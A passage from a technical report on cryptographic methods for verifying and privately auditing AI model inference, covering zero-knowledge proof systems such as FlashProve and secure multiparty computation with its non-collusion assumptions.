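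Sumcheck or a similar method then handles the matrix products. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related technique, in which a random number $z$ is used to combine all the entries of a product into one equation. Multiplying an $a\times n$ matrix by an $n\times b$ matrix then takes on the order of $an+nb$ equations instead of $abn$.

Softmax is harder. A model uses it to turn a list of scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into positive shares that add up to one:

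$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}}.$$

The division is manageable because a prover can show that $p=u/v$ by showing that $pv=u$. The exponentials are harder because they have no convenient expression as sums or products. The usual solution is a public table that lists the exponential of every rounded input. The prover shows that each pair of input and output it used is in the table, so the proof doesn't have to compute any exponentials. The tables in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) have 65,536 rows each. Similar tables handle the curved functions in the rest of the layer, with an average error of 0.02 to 0.03 per cent. The tables made no measurable difference to how well three models predicted the next word in two collections of text.

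Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer to a similar size, involves a square root. NanoZK also uses a table for this, while the 2025 design uses whole-number inequalities instead. For a layer with the values 3, 4 and 5, the squares add up to 50, and dividing by 3 gives 16 with remainder 2. The design adds 1 for numerical stability, which makes 17. The prover then claims that the root, rounded down, is 4, and the verifier only has to confirm that $4^2\le17<5^2$.

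If the proofs for separate layers were not linked, a prover could make a valid proof for layer 5 using an input that layer 4 never produced. In NanoZK, the prover commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, and the verifier checks that the value at the end of one proof matches the value at the start of the next. Each proof also shows that the layer's weights match the published commitment to the whole model.

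The techniques described so far do not keep the weights secret. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learned that the formula for $B$ equals 16 at one point. That formula has only four coefficients, so a few more such values would let the verifier solve for all of $B$. A zero-knowledge version hides each message behind random numbers that cancel out in the checks. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool from Succinct that adds this protection to one family of proof systems with about 3 per cent more work by the prover, although the thirty pages of mathematics behind it had not yet been peer reviewed. A proof can be short and sound without being zero-knowledge, so anyone who sells such proofs has to show separately that they keep the weights secret.

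The last step removes the need for the prover and verifier to interact. So far the verifier has had to send fresh random numbers while the prover waits, and a regulator who reads the exchange a year later cannot tell whether the two parties rehearsed it. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in the 1980s that the prover can instead hash everything it has sent so far and use the result in place of the verifier's next random number. The prover cannot tailor an error to that number, because changing any earlier message changes the hash. It can therefore write out the whole exchange alone, and anyone can recompute the hashes.

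A cheat can now try repeatedly in private, though, so the chance that any one attempt succeeds must be tiny. If that chance is one in $2^{100}$, someone making a trillion attempts a second would expect to wait about 40 billion years for a success. The hash must also cover the commitment, the input and the output. If the software leaves one out, a cheat may be able to choose it after seeing the random numbers.

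### The statement that the proof establishes

Write $W$ for the weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $c$ for the published commitment and $s$ for the secret random number that went into it. The proof establishes that

$$\text{there exist } W \text{ and } s \text{ such that } c=\mathrm{Com}(W,s)\ \text{ and }\ y=f(W,x).$$

Here $f$ is the model's architecture (the public description of its layers and their sizes), and $\mathrm{Com}$ is the method used to commit. The verifier has $f$, $x$, $y$ and $c$, and the prover keeps $W$ and $s$ secret.

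Proving only that a suitable $W$ exists would be rather weak. A hash is much shorter than a model, so a vast number of possible files share every hash value. Proof systems for this purpose therefore establish that the prover knows a suitable $W$. Since nobody can find a second file with the same hash, that $W$ must be the one the laboratory committed to.

The commitment $c$ is also the only part of the proof that identifies the model. If the weights are public, anyone can compute $c$ and confirm that it belongs to, say, a particular release of Llama. If they are secret, the verifier can confirm that the same model produced outputs in March and in June, but must trust the laboratory about which model it is.

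### Proofs for small models

Published systems are hard to compare because some prove the whole path from prompt to chosen word and others prove only parts of it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system, as producing a proof of about 200 KB for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. zkLLM ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU two generations older than Blackwell. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), however, describes zkLLM as covering only specific components such as softmax. Gailly and colleagues present a competing system, so they have a reason to judge zkLLM's coverage strictly, but a customer who wants to know where an answer came from does need a proof of the whole path.

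*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, up to 279 times faster than earlier systems. Gailly and colleagues call it a partial implementation for a single token. GPT-2, a 2019 model, has become the standard test case, and its smallest version has only 124 million weights.

A model writes a 512-token answer by running 512 times, each time on a slightly longer text. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a single pass over the finished text instead of proving each run separately. Each prediction depends only on the text before it, so one pass reproduces them all. The rounding depends only on the weights, so it doesn't change as the text grows.

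With this method, zkAgent needed 0.40 seconds per token on GPT-2 for a text of 512 tokens, and verification took 0.42 seconds. The paper reports that zkAgent is 767 times faster than zkGPT, which implies that zkGPT would have taken over 40 hours for the same text. At 25 seconds for each of the 512 tokens, it would have taken only about 3.6 hours, so the comparison probably depends on how zkGPT handles long inputs. The zkAgent proofs also cover the first step, turning words into numbers, and the last, choosing the next token.

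DeepProve, developed mainly by the company Lagrange Labs, reached a similar speed by a similar route. It proves that the output sequence is correct instead of following the computation that produced it. Gailly and colleagues measured 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds, and up to 1,855 tokens a minute when they spread the work over several machines. Google released Gemma 3 in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and the paper's abstract does not specify which size was tested. It took only about twice as long per token as GPT-2, which suggests it was one of the smallest.

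NanoZK estimates that a proof would take roughly 68 seconds for one GPT-2 layer, or about 14 minutes for all twelve. This assumes a GPU speedup taken from another project. GPT-2's layers are 768 numbers wide, but complete proofs were run only for layers up to 128 wide, which took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. At a width of 256, proving the attention part alone (the part that relates words to one another) took 184 seconds, and the complete proof ran out of memory at 64 GB. Each proof is under 4 KB, and separate machines can work on separate layers, but proving layers in parallel on the processor used in the tests was only 2.66 times faster.

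The 2025 design with the equation in $z$ also has a version for a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. It cuts every matrix into small segments and makes a separate proof for each. It then merges the proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a proof that both were valid, until only one remains. This final proof is the same size however large the model is. But the prover still has to make all the small proofs, and in early 2026 most researchers thought that this ruled out real use. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

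### Attestable's claim

On 11 August 2026 an Israeli start-up, Attestable, announced $20 million of funding. Its launch post, quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, claimed that the company had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it said "was considered impossible." The company's technical post reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100 with a 16,000-token text, and 77 tokens a second with four 4,000-token texts at once. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and an ordinary processor verifies them in 0.16 to 0.65 seconds.

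DeepProve proves about three tokens a second on GPT-2, which has 1/250 as many weights as the model in Attestable's figures. If those figures are right, the usual view of how much computation these proofs need is far out of date.

Outsiders can't check Attestable's figures. In an analysis dated 12 August, noze points out that the company has not named its proof system, published a soundness analysis or provided anything that would let a third party repeat the tests. Attestable also hasn't stated how much memory the prover needs. It calls the figures alpha results. In one passage it lists two limitations, the limit of 16,000 tokens and the rounding of matrix products to whole numbers, but in another it describes the rounding as the only one.

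Outsiders can't tell whether Attestable's proofs are zero-knowledge, because the company hasn't published its protocol. The company uses the term, and CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports its claim that the method keeps the model confidential. Two of its three founders worked at StarkWare, an established company in this field. No independent replication has appeared. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic noted that Attestable had still released no code.

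### FlashProve

The better evidence that proofs now take fewer computing resources comes from FlashProve, a system that Anthropic published with its code on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token.

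Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and verifying it takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor or 21 seconds on a single thread. The prover must first spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, but one commitment serves about 16 million requests. The GPU needs only 80 GB of memory, far less than the model occupies, because the prover loads the weights in segments from about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

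An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

Proving an inference still takes far more computation than running the model. Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and found that the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time across its runs and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This overhead is slightly under two orders of magnitude, while earlier estimates put it at several. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison was with reading a prompt. Writing an answer token by token uses much more GPU time per token than reading a prompt all at once, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long answers.

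Proving the answers to the auditor's 500 questions is practical. If each question and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all of them in under an hour and twenty minutes. The proofs would come to about 9 GB, and a single computer could check them in two and a half hours. (Turning 500 proved answers into a proved score takes a further step, which belongs with outside audits.) For every 1,000 GPUs that read prompts, a company that wanted to prove every answer it serves would need about 70,000 more to make the proofs. It could instead prove only a sample, or use lighter proofs that open only part of the computation, such as those proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

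FlashProve's results make Attestable's claimed speed somewhat more plausible. The number of active weights multiplied by the tokens proved per second is $17\times110$, or 1,870 billion, for FlashProve and $31\times53$, or 1,643 billion, for Attestable. The two groups, which share a connection to StarkWare, therefore report similar rates on the same GPU. The comparison is crude, because the models differ in structure and Attestable's texts were up to sixteen times as long. It also does not show whether Attestable's proofs are sound or keep the weights secret.

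| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | A100 GPU | under 15 min | about 200 KB | – | Measured; whether it covers the whole path is in dispute |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 32-thread processor | under 25 s | – | – | Measured; one token, partial |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer, width 128 | Ordinary processor | 94 s | 5.7 KB | – | Measured |
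| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, twelve layers | GPU | about 14 min | about 83 KB | – | Projected |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s | Measured; whole path |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | Measured; whole path |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, size not stated | – | 0.70 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | Measured; whole path |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 s per token | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | Company's claim; no code or protocol |
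| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 0.009 s per token | 18.78 MB | 17 s | Measured by its developer; code public |

The figures for FlashProve come from Anthropic, which built it. Unlike Attestable's figures, they can be tested by anyone with a suitable GPU, because the weights of Llama 4 Maverick are available for download. FlashProve is still a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens (under 800 English words) for question and answer together, and it works only with mixture-of-experts models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

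### The rounded model and the served model

All these systems prove statements about a model whose numbers are rounded under fixed rules. Companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a GPU may change that order when it handles a different number of requests.

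The rounded model's scores differ only slightly from the served model's, but a model chooses its next token by comparing scores, so a slight difference can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Every later token then follows from a different text. If the two models agree on 99 per cent of tokens, the chance that they agree on all of a 500-token answer is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 per cent.

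Ticong reports that an Anthropic team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model, and no reply matched at every position. An honest provider that served its usual model and then tried to prove its answers under this exact-match rule would have failed on all 192.

One solution is to serve the rounded model itself. The proof then covers exactly what the customer receives, but the provider has to accept any effect of the rounding on quality and speed. Models also often pick among likely tokens at random, so the provider would have to make those picks reproducible. Gong and colleagues explain that a public, committed seed can do this.

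FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the model's top choice but gives a weaker guarantee. This looks more convenient for a company that already serves millions of people, but it lets a dishonest provider steer the answer somewhat, within the tolerance. The acceptable amount of steering depends on the use. A customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model can probably tolerate more than an investigator who suspects that an attacker has altered a few important words.

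Attestable says that it proves everything except the matrix products in floating point. If so, it only narrows the gap, because the matrix products are most of the computation.

### Bugs in the statement and in the software

A valid zero-knowledge proof can establish the wrong thing, as happened in 2026 in a different field, quantum cryptanalysis. Google did not want to publish its quantum circuits for breaking a type of encryption, so it released zero-knowledge proofs of how few resources they used. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm then forged a proof of a better result, which passed Google's own verification code. Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, while the forged proof was for a circuit with none.

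Trail of Bits exploited errors in the program whose correct execution the proof established, including mistakes in how that program handled memory, without breaking the cryptography. The proof correctly showed that the program had run and accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Nobody could have found the forgery by inspecting the proof, because it looked just like one from a real improvement.

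A proof of inference involves a much longer list of equations, covering every rounding step and every table. For example, if the prover did not have to show that a remainder is smaller than 256, it could shift the results of any layer and still pass every other check.

Anthropic proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The team wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. This is considerably more assurance than most such systems offer. However, Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check.

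The prover has no formal guarantee. An error in it could not make the verifier accept a false statement, since the verifier trusts nothing the prover sends, but it could leak the weights, which the prover holds and is supposed to hide. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights, and this version does not protect against that. The customer therefore depends mainly on the verifier being correct, while the laboratory depends on the prover to keep its weights secret.

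NanoZK's proofs may also become insecure, because they rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a machine could forge new proofs, though a public log would protect older ones, as it does with attestations. Attestable says that its proofs would resist quantum computers, but outsiders cannot yet check this claim either.

### What remains outside the proof

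The statement $y=f(W,x)$ covers only one pass from an input to an output, so proving how the weights were produced requires a separate proof of training. Gong and colleagues show that a proof also binds the output only to the committed weights, not to the amount of computing the provider did.

The proof also does not cover what happens around the model. Many services add their own instructions before the user's question, and those instructions are part of $x$. If the verifier sees only the user's question, the provider has to commit to the rest, or it could add a sentence telling the model to recommend a sponsor's product. Agents, which are models that call other programs such as a web search, present a similar problem, because a provider could run the right model but feed it invented search results. The zkAgent proofs include evidence that each tool's reply came from an authenticated connection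 or that the tool's program ran correctly. Making the whole proof for one real run of a coding assistant took just under 100 seconds.

The prover still sees the prompt. NanoZK can hide the input from the verifier, so a regulator could confirm that a committed model answered a secret question without learning the question. As the prover, however, the laboratory would still read the auditor's 500 questions. It can't retrain the model for this test because it has already committed to the weights, but it can train its next model on the questions, so the auditor would have to write a new set each time.

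## Secure multiparty computation and the assumption of non-collusion

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can hide the model's weights from the auditor and also hide the auditor's questions from the laboratory, as long as the servers running the computation don't combine the data they hold.

### Arithmetic on numbers that nobody sees

Suppose the auditor wants two servers, A and B, to work with the number 6 without learning it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The auditor gives server A a random number, say 50, and gives server B 57, because 50 + 57 = 107, which has a remainder of 6. Server A holds only a random number. Server B can't work out the secret from 57 either, because it could still be any number from 0 to 100. For example, it would be 0 if A held 44, and 1 if A held 45. This method is called secret sharing, and 50 and 57 are shares of 6.

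The servers can add secret numbers without communicating. For example, if 6 is split into shares of 50 and 57 modulo 101, and the laboratory splits 7 into 20 and 88, server A adds 50 and 20 to get 70. Server B adds 57 and 88 to get 145, which is 44 modulo 101. Adding 70 and 44 gives 114, which reduces to 13, the sum of 6 and 7. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public number without communicating. To triple a secret, for instance, each server triples its own share.

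Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product $(50+57)(20+88)$ contains terms such as $50\times88$, and neither server has both of those numbers. In 1991 Donald Beaver published a solution that most systems still use. Before the computation, the servers receive shares of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and $c=ab$. Neither server knows the numbers themselves. Take $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=6$, and call the secrets $x=6$ and $y=7$. The servers exchange their shares of $x-a$ and $y-b$, so both learn that each difference is 4. Then

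$$xy=c+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+(x-a)(y-b)=6+4\cdot3+4\cdot2+4\cdot4=42.$$

The differences are now public and the servers hold shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so each server can compute its share of 42 alone. The public difference of 4 doesn't reveal $x$, because a secret of 60 and an $a$ of 56 would also give 4.

The servers can use each triple only once. If $a=2$ also masked a second secret, 9, the difference would be 7, and anyone who compared it with the earlier 4 would know that the second secret is larger by 3. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for private inference, rules out reusing masks for this reason.

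Every multiplication of two secrets therefore uses up a triple and requires a message in each direction. The servers can bundle the messages for a whole matrix product into one exchange, but softmax needs many. Implementations usually start softmax by finding the largest score. The servers can't tell from random shares which of two secrets is larger, so each comparison takes a small protocol. Finding the largest of 1,024 scores by knockout takes ten stages, which must run one after another. The exponentials and the division then require further exchanges.

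Suppose a model has 32 layers, each layer needs 30 exchanges, and an exchange between distant servers takes 60 milliseconds. The servers would then spend about 58 seconds per token just waiting for messages. In private inference, softmax and similar functions take more time than the matrix products (Das, Azad and Saxena, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, 2026).

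Function secret sharing replaces most of these exchanges with keys prepared in advance. Suppose the servers need to know whether a secret number, 6, is less than 10. A dealer, who prepares material but sees no secrets, has chosen a random mask of 40 and given each server a key for testing whether the masked value is between 40 and 49. The servers reveal the masked value, 46. Each server then applies its key to 46 and gets a share of the answer without sending another message. Neither key alone reveals the mask. But every such operation on every number needs its own keys, and a language model performs an enormous number of these operations.

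### Who must stay apart

The arrangements differ in who could break them.

When the laboratory and the auditor each run one of the two servers, neither has a reason to pool its shares, but they have to create the correlated random numbers themselves or use other cryptography. BumbleBee, a two-party system of this kind, computes matrix products with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

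With three servers, a common design splits 6 into 50, 30 and 27 and gives each server a different two of these shares. Every product of two shares is then available to at least one server, so the servers can multiply without triples. But any two servers together hold all three shares, so the system needs what cryptographers call an honest majority.

Adding a dealer makes a two-server protocol faster but creates more ways to collude. The servers know that $x-a=4$ and the dealer knows that $a=2$, so the dealer and either server can together work out that $x=6$. A dealer who can read the messages between the servers can work out $x$ alone, so the servers have to encrypt their traffic.

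| Arrangement | Who must not collude | What they would learn together |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and auditor run one server each | No outsider is involved | Only what one of them chose to give away |
| Two hired servers | The two servers | Weights, questions and answers |
| Three servers | Any two of them | Weights, questions and answers |
| Two servers and a dealer | The two servers, or the dealer and either server | Weights, questions and answers |

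Some systems are described as secure multiparty computation but don't provide its guarantee of secrecy. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, give each server some of the model's layers instead of secret shares of every number. They argue that one honest server is enough to stop the others from rebuilding the model. But with Llama 3.1 8B split in two, each server received about 3.3 billion of the 8 billion weights in readable form, whereas a single server in a secret-sharing scheme gets nothing useful.

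The numbers that pass between a model's layers can also expose the prompt. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from these numbers for models with public weights. The design by Shrestha and colleagues relies on the servers not having the model's first steps, so it would be vulnerable mainly when the model is public.

### Minutes per token and terabytes of keys

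In 2023, PUMA, a three-server system, took roughly five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. This was progress, because the largest model in the previous year's systems had 0.34 billion. Das and colleagues, who reviewed 62 systems published since 2022, put the time for PUMA's second token at 164 seconds on a fast local network.

SIGMA (2024) uses two servers with GPUs and a dealer who prepares function-secret-sharing keys. One pass through a model with 7 to 13 billion weights took 23 to 38 seconds, and the servers exchanged 12 to 19 GB. Those times exclude preparing and delivering the keys, which totaled 255 to 419 GB.

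FuseFSS improves on SIGMA by handling the non-linear functions with one general method instead of a custom protocol for each. Ma and colleagues report that it runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on BERT and GPT-style models, with keys 20 to 24 per cent smaller. If that saving carried over to SIGMA's largest model, the keys would shrink from 419 GB to about 325 GB, still far too large for most purposes.

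Das and colleagues find that model size stopped growing at SIGMA's 13 billion weights. FLUTE handled a larger model, with 70 billion weights, but it offers weaker protection because it encrypts only part of the computation. CryptoMoE's model is also larger, but it is a different kind of model, which has 16.4 billion weights and uses only about 2.8 billion of them per token.

It is also hard to tell which system is best. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, only Euston and NEXUS can be compared directly, with matching security assumptions, models and ways of measuring performance. Even this comparison is possible only because one team rebuilt the other's system, and the two papers still differ on whether the user's preparation counts towards the total time.

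Das and colleagues estimated the resources needed at 70 billion weights by extrapolating from each system's own measurements. The table adds the time needed to send the data at full speed over a 100 Mbit/s link, which carries 12.5 MB a second, and over a 100 Gbit/s link, which carries a thousand times as much.

| System | Published time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Projected time, 70 billion | Projected data, 70 billion | At 100 Mbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
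|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, traffic between servers | 23–38 s | about 115 s | 58 GB | 77 min | 4.6 s |
| SIGMA, keys from the dealer | – | – | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | 112 s |
| PUMA | 164 s | about 27 min | 21 GB | 28 min | 1.7 s |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | about 2.3 hours | 18 GB | 24 min | 1.4 s |

An ordinary office connection is too slow for any of this. On a data-centre link, the traffic between the servers matters little, but delivering SIGMA's keys takes about as long as the computation. A faster link also doesn't shorten the delay in each exchange between distant cities.

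Each query probably needs fresh keys. Das and colleagues describe the keys in one passage as a one-time setup, but they also count them per query, and Ma and colleagues state that every inference consumes new ones. If the auditor's 500 questions each needed a one-token answer from a 70-billion-weight model, the servers would work for 16 hours and use up 700 TB of keys. With 100-token answers, the test would take over two months. Training under MPC would be even less practical, because it requires far more passes and also involves computing weight updates.

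### A private answer can be a wrong one

All of this work hides data, but most of it does not show that the answer is right. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties, who try to learn secrets but follow the protocol. Only four allow for malicious parties, who may do anything, and the assumptions of the other three are unclear. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of AI services, notes that research on cryptographic inference assumes a curious provider. That assumption does not cover a dishonest provider, such as one that a customer suspects of using a cheaper model to write the answers.

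Corrupting the result is easy. In the multiplication above, server B can add 1 to its final share, and the servers will announce 43 instead of 42. A dealer who supplied $c=7$ instead of 6 would cause the same error. The cheat doesn't need to know any secrets. A server whose operator wanted the model to look safe could add a large number to its share of the score for "No" every time the model chose a word, without seeing any of the questions.

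Protocols with malicious security usually defend against this with tags. Each value's tag is the value multiplied by a secret number $\alpha$, which no server knows, and the servers hold shares of the tag as well as the value. With $\alpha=5$, the tag of 42 is 210, which is 8 modulo 101. To pass off 43 as the answer, server B would also have to increase the tag by exactly 5, and it has only one chance in 101 of guessing that. Real systems use much larger numbers. The tags at least double how many numbers each server stores, and multiplication needs tagged triples too. Das and colleagues describe the overhead as substantial. Ma and colleagues name SHARK as a system that offers malicious security with function secret sharing.

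A server can still refuse to continue, and tags can't detect servers that pool their shares. Tags also don't show whether the laboratory supplied the right weights. The protocol computes correctly on whatever inputs it receives, so the laboratory could enter a safer model than the one it sells unless the protocol also checks the weights against the published commitment.

The protocol may also run an altered version of the model. According to Das and colleagues, only seven of the 62 systems compute the model exactly. Another 40 approximate it, typically by replacing softmax with a function that is easier to compute on shares, and 14 change its structure. As with a compressed model, a score from an approximated or restructured model may not hold for the original.

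Even a complete record of the servers' messages would not convince the regulator, who took no part in the computation. Two colluding servers could fabricate a record of a run that never happened, and nobody could tell it from a real one because every message looks random.

MPC-in-the-head, a technique Yuval Ishai and colleagues introduced in 2007, turns a multiparty computation into a proof that anyone can check. The prover simulates all the parties on its own computer and commits to a record of what each one saw. The verifier then opens some of these records at random and checks that they agree. With three simulated parties, a false result requires at least one pair of records to disagree, so a verifier who opens two of the three catches a cheat at least a third of the time. After 70 repetitions, a cheat's chance of escaping detection is below one in a trillion. No collusion is possible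 because there is only one real party. However, that party has to hold all the data, so the laboratory would read the auditor's questions.

### Checks hidden inside a private prompt

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a different check, in which the user hides test tokens in a prompt that the provider can't read. The user places three of these tokens at random positions and blocks the model from relating them to the rest of the prompt, so they don't affect the answer. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the user compares the scores for the test tokens with a list of correct scores that a trusted party computed beforehand.

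The scores identify a model precisely enough to detect a single step of further training. In the paper's tests, the total difference between two sets of scores was at most 10.9 for honest runs of the same model and at least 471 after one more training step. The tests covered models with up to 8 billion weights in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A private protocol rounds differently, so the trusted party would presumably have to prepare its list using the protocol's rounding.

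Hidden tokens reveal a swapped model but don't reliably reveal that a provider has skipped part of the work. With a 100-token prompt and three hidden tokens, a provider that skips one random position escapes detection 97 per cent of the time. The paper's second protocol therefore alters the whole prompt slightly, in one of 100 ways that only the user knows, and a small program guesses from the output which alteration the user chose. The guess is right about 99 per cent of the time, and a provider that skipped a position has at most a 1 per cent chance of matching the alteration by luck.

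Neither figure is good enough for an important decision. The user accepts an answer only if the guess is right at every position. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider would fail on 63 per cent of 100-token prompts. The errors may well not be independent, since every token gets the same disturbance. The user could also tolerate a few mismatches, but that would weaken detection. A 1 per cent chance of escape is fine against a company that cheats every day, because the user will soon catch it, but much worse against someone who wants to falsify one answer.

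On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the second protocol took 22 seconds to produce a token using SIGMA, while the zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 370 seconds to prove one on the same type of GPU. This advantage probably no longer holds against newer proof systems. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt on Llama 4. (FlashProve's overall rate implies only nine seconds, presumably because that rate spreads the work over many requests.) If work is measured as active weights multiplied by tokens, FlashProve does about seven times as much per second as the SIGMA-based protocol even at 58.8 seconds, although on a newer GPU. The hidden checks still have the advantage of hiding the prompt from the provider. But they require public weights, a trusted party to prepare the list and the small program, and servers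 that do not all collude, since together they could pool their shares and find the hidden tokens.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) allows both servers to be malicious as long as they don't collude. The user checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The paper reports speeds 11 to 14 times SIGMA's, with the servers doing no work beyond ordinary inference. A user can run Llama 2 with 70 billion weights while storing 179 MB, compared with 140 GB for the model itself. This model is well past the 13-billion-weight plateau, though Das and colleagues had closed their collection in July, before this work appeared.

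The method's speed depends on the weights being public, because each server can then multiply its own share without using a multiplication triple or exchanging messages. Merbaum and colleagues describe the method as delegating matrix-vector products. They add that a trusted party must set up the check and must not collude with the server doing the computation. A system that tolerates malicious servers therefore still depends on two separate assumptions of non-collusion.

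Maverick itself needs only one server. Suppose a public weight is 3, the user's secret is 6, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The user adds a random mask of 50 and sends 56. The server returns $3\times56=168\equiv67$. The user subtracts $3\times50=150\equiv49$ and gets 18, which is $3\times6$. For a full matrix, multiplying the mask by the weights would take as much work as the original product, so Maverick builds each mask from a few precomputed pieces. The user checks the results with a variant of Freivalds' test and computes softmax and the other non-linear functions locally.

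If the user checks results but doesn't hide the prompt, a laptop can get 7 to 15 tokens a second from Llama 4 with 400 billion weights, a model it couldn't run on its own. Hiding the prompt requires an exchange for every matrix product, so it suits a trusted GPU beside untrusted ones better than a laptop at home. Merbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the precomputed data take up far more of the user's storage than in Gupta and colleagues' system.

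None of this helps the laboratory that keeps its weights secret, because a Maverick user sees the numbers that enter and leave each matrix and could solve for the weights after enough queries. The fast results of 2026 apply to a customer who rents computing power to run a public model. When both the weights and the questions are secret, SIGMA's figures of seconds and terabytes are still the better guide.

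### When separate parties stay separate

Outsiders can rarely observe collusion, so the case for non-collusion has to rest on the parties' interests and circumstances. Suppose the laboratory hires two contractors to run the servers. It pays both and would like to see the auditor's questions. It could arrange for them to collude in a single conversation, and the auditor would never find out. The auditor therefore has very little reason to accept this arrangement, even if the contractors are separate companies with separate staff.

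Rivals are more believable as non-colluding parties, depending on what they compete over. Two cloud companies that sell secure computing would both lose customers if their collusion became known, and either might gain by exposing the other. Two AI companies that compete with the laboratory would be a poor choice, because by pooling their shares they would each get a free copy of its model. At least one server should be run by someone whom a leak would hurt.

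The simplest arrangement is for the laboratory and the auditor to run one server each. Adding a dealer speeds up the computation, but the dealer can collude with the laboratory to reveal the auditor's questions, or with the auditor to reveal the model's weights, so both have to trust the same outsider. A third server creates the same problem. The published figures suggest that working without an outsider is slow. BumbleBee, which has no dealer, takes 832 seconds a token, compared with 23 to 38 for SIGMA, which has one, although BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors and SIGMA on GPUs.

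Someone may obtain both servers' shares even if the operators never intend to collude. If both servers run in the same cloud company's data centre, its administrators may be able to read both. If both use the same software, an intruder may be able to break into each of them through the same flaw. A government can order two companies in its jurisdiction to hand over their shares and forbid them to disclose the order. Using operators in different countries, with different software and hosting companies, would make the non-collusion assumption more plausible, but every exchange between them would take longer.

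Secure multiparty computation also requires the laboratory's agreement. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. To take part, the laboratory would have to send shares of its model weights, its most valuable asset, to machines that it doesn't control. It may be more willing to split stored weights, or the key that encrypts them, among several custodians, because nobody has to compute on those shares.

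Finally, the promise not to collude has to hold for as long as the shares exist. Two rival companies may keep their shares apart during a test, but one may buy the other five years later. If both still have their shares, the merged company can rebuild the weights and the questions. The parties can agree to delete their shares after the test, but nobody can prove that no copy remains.

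## Sampling, recomputation and combined methods

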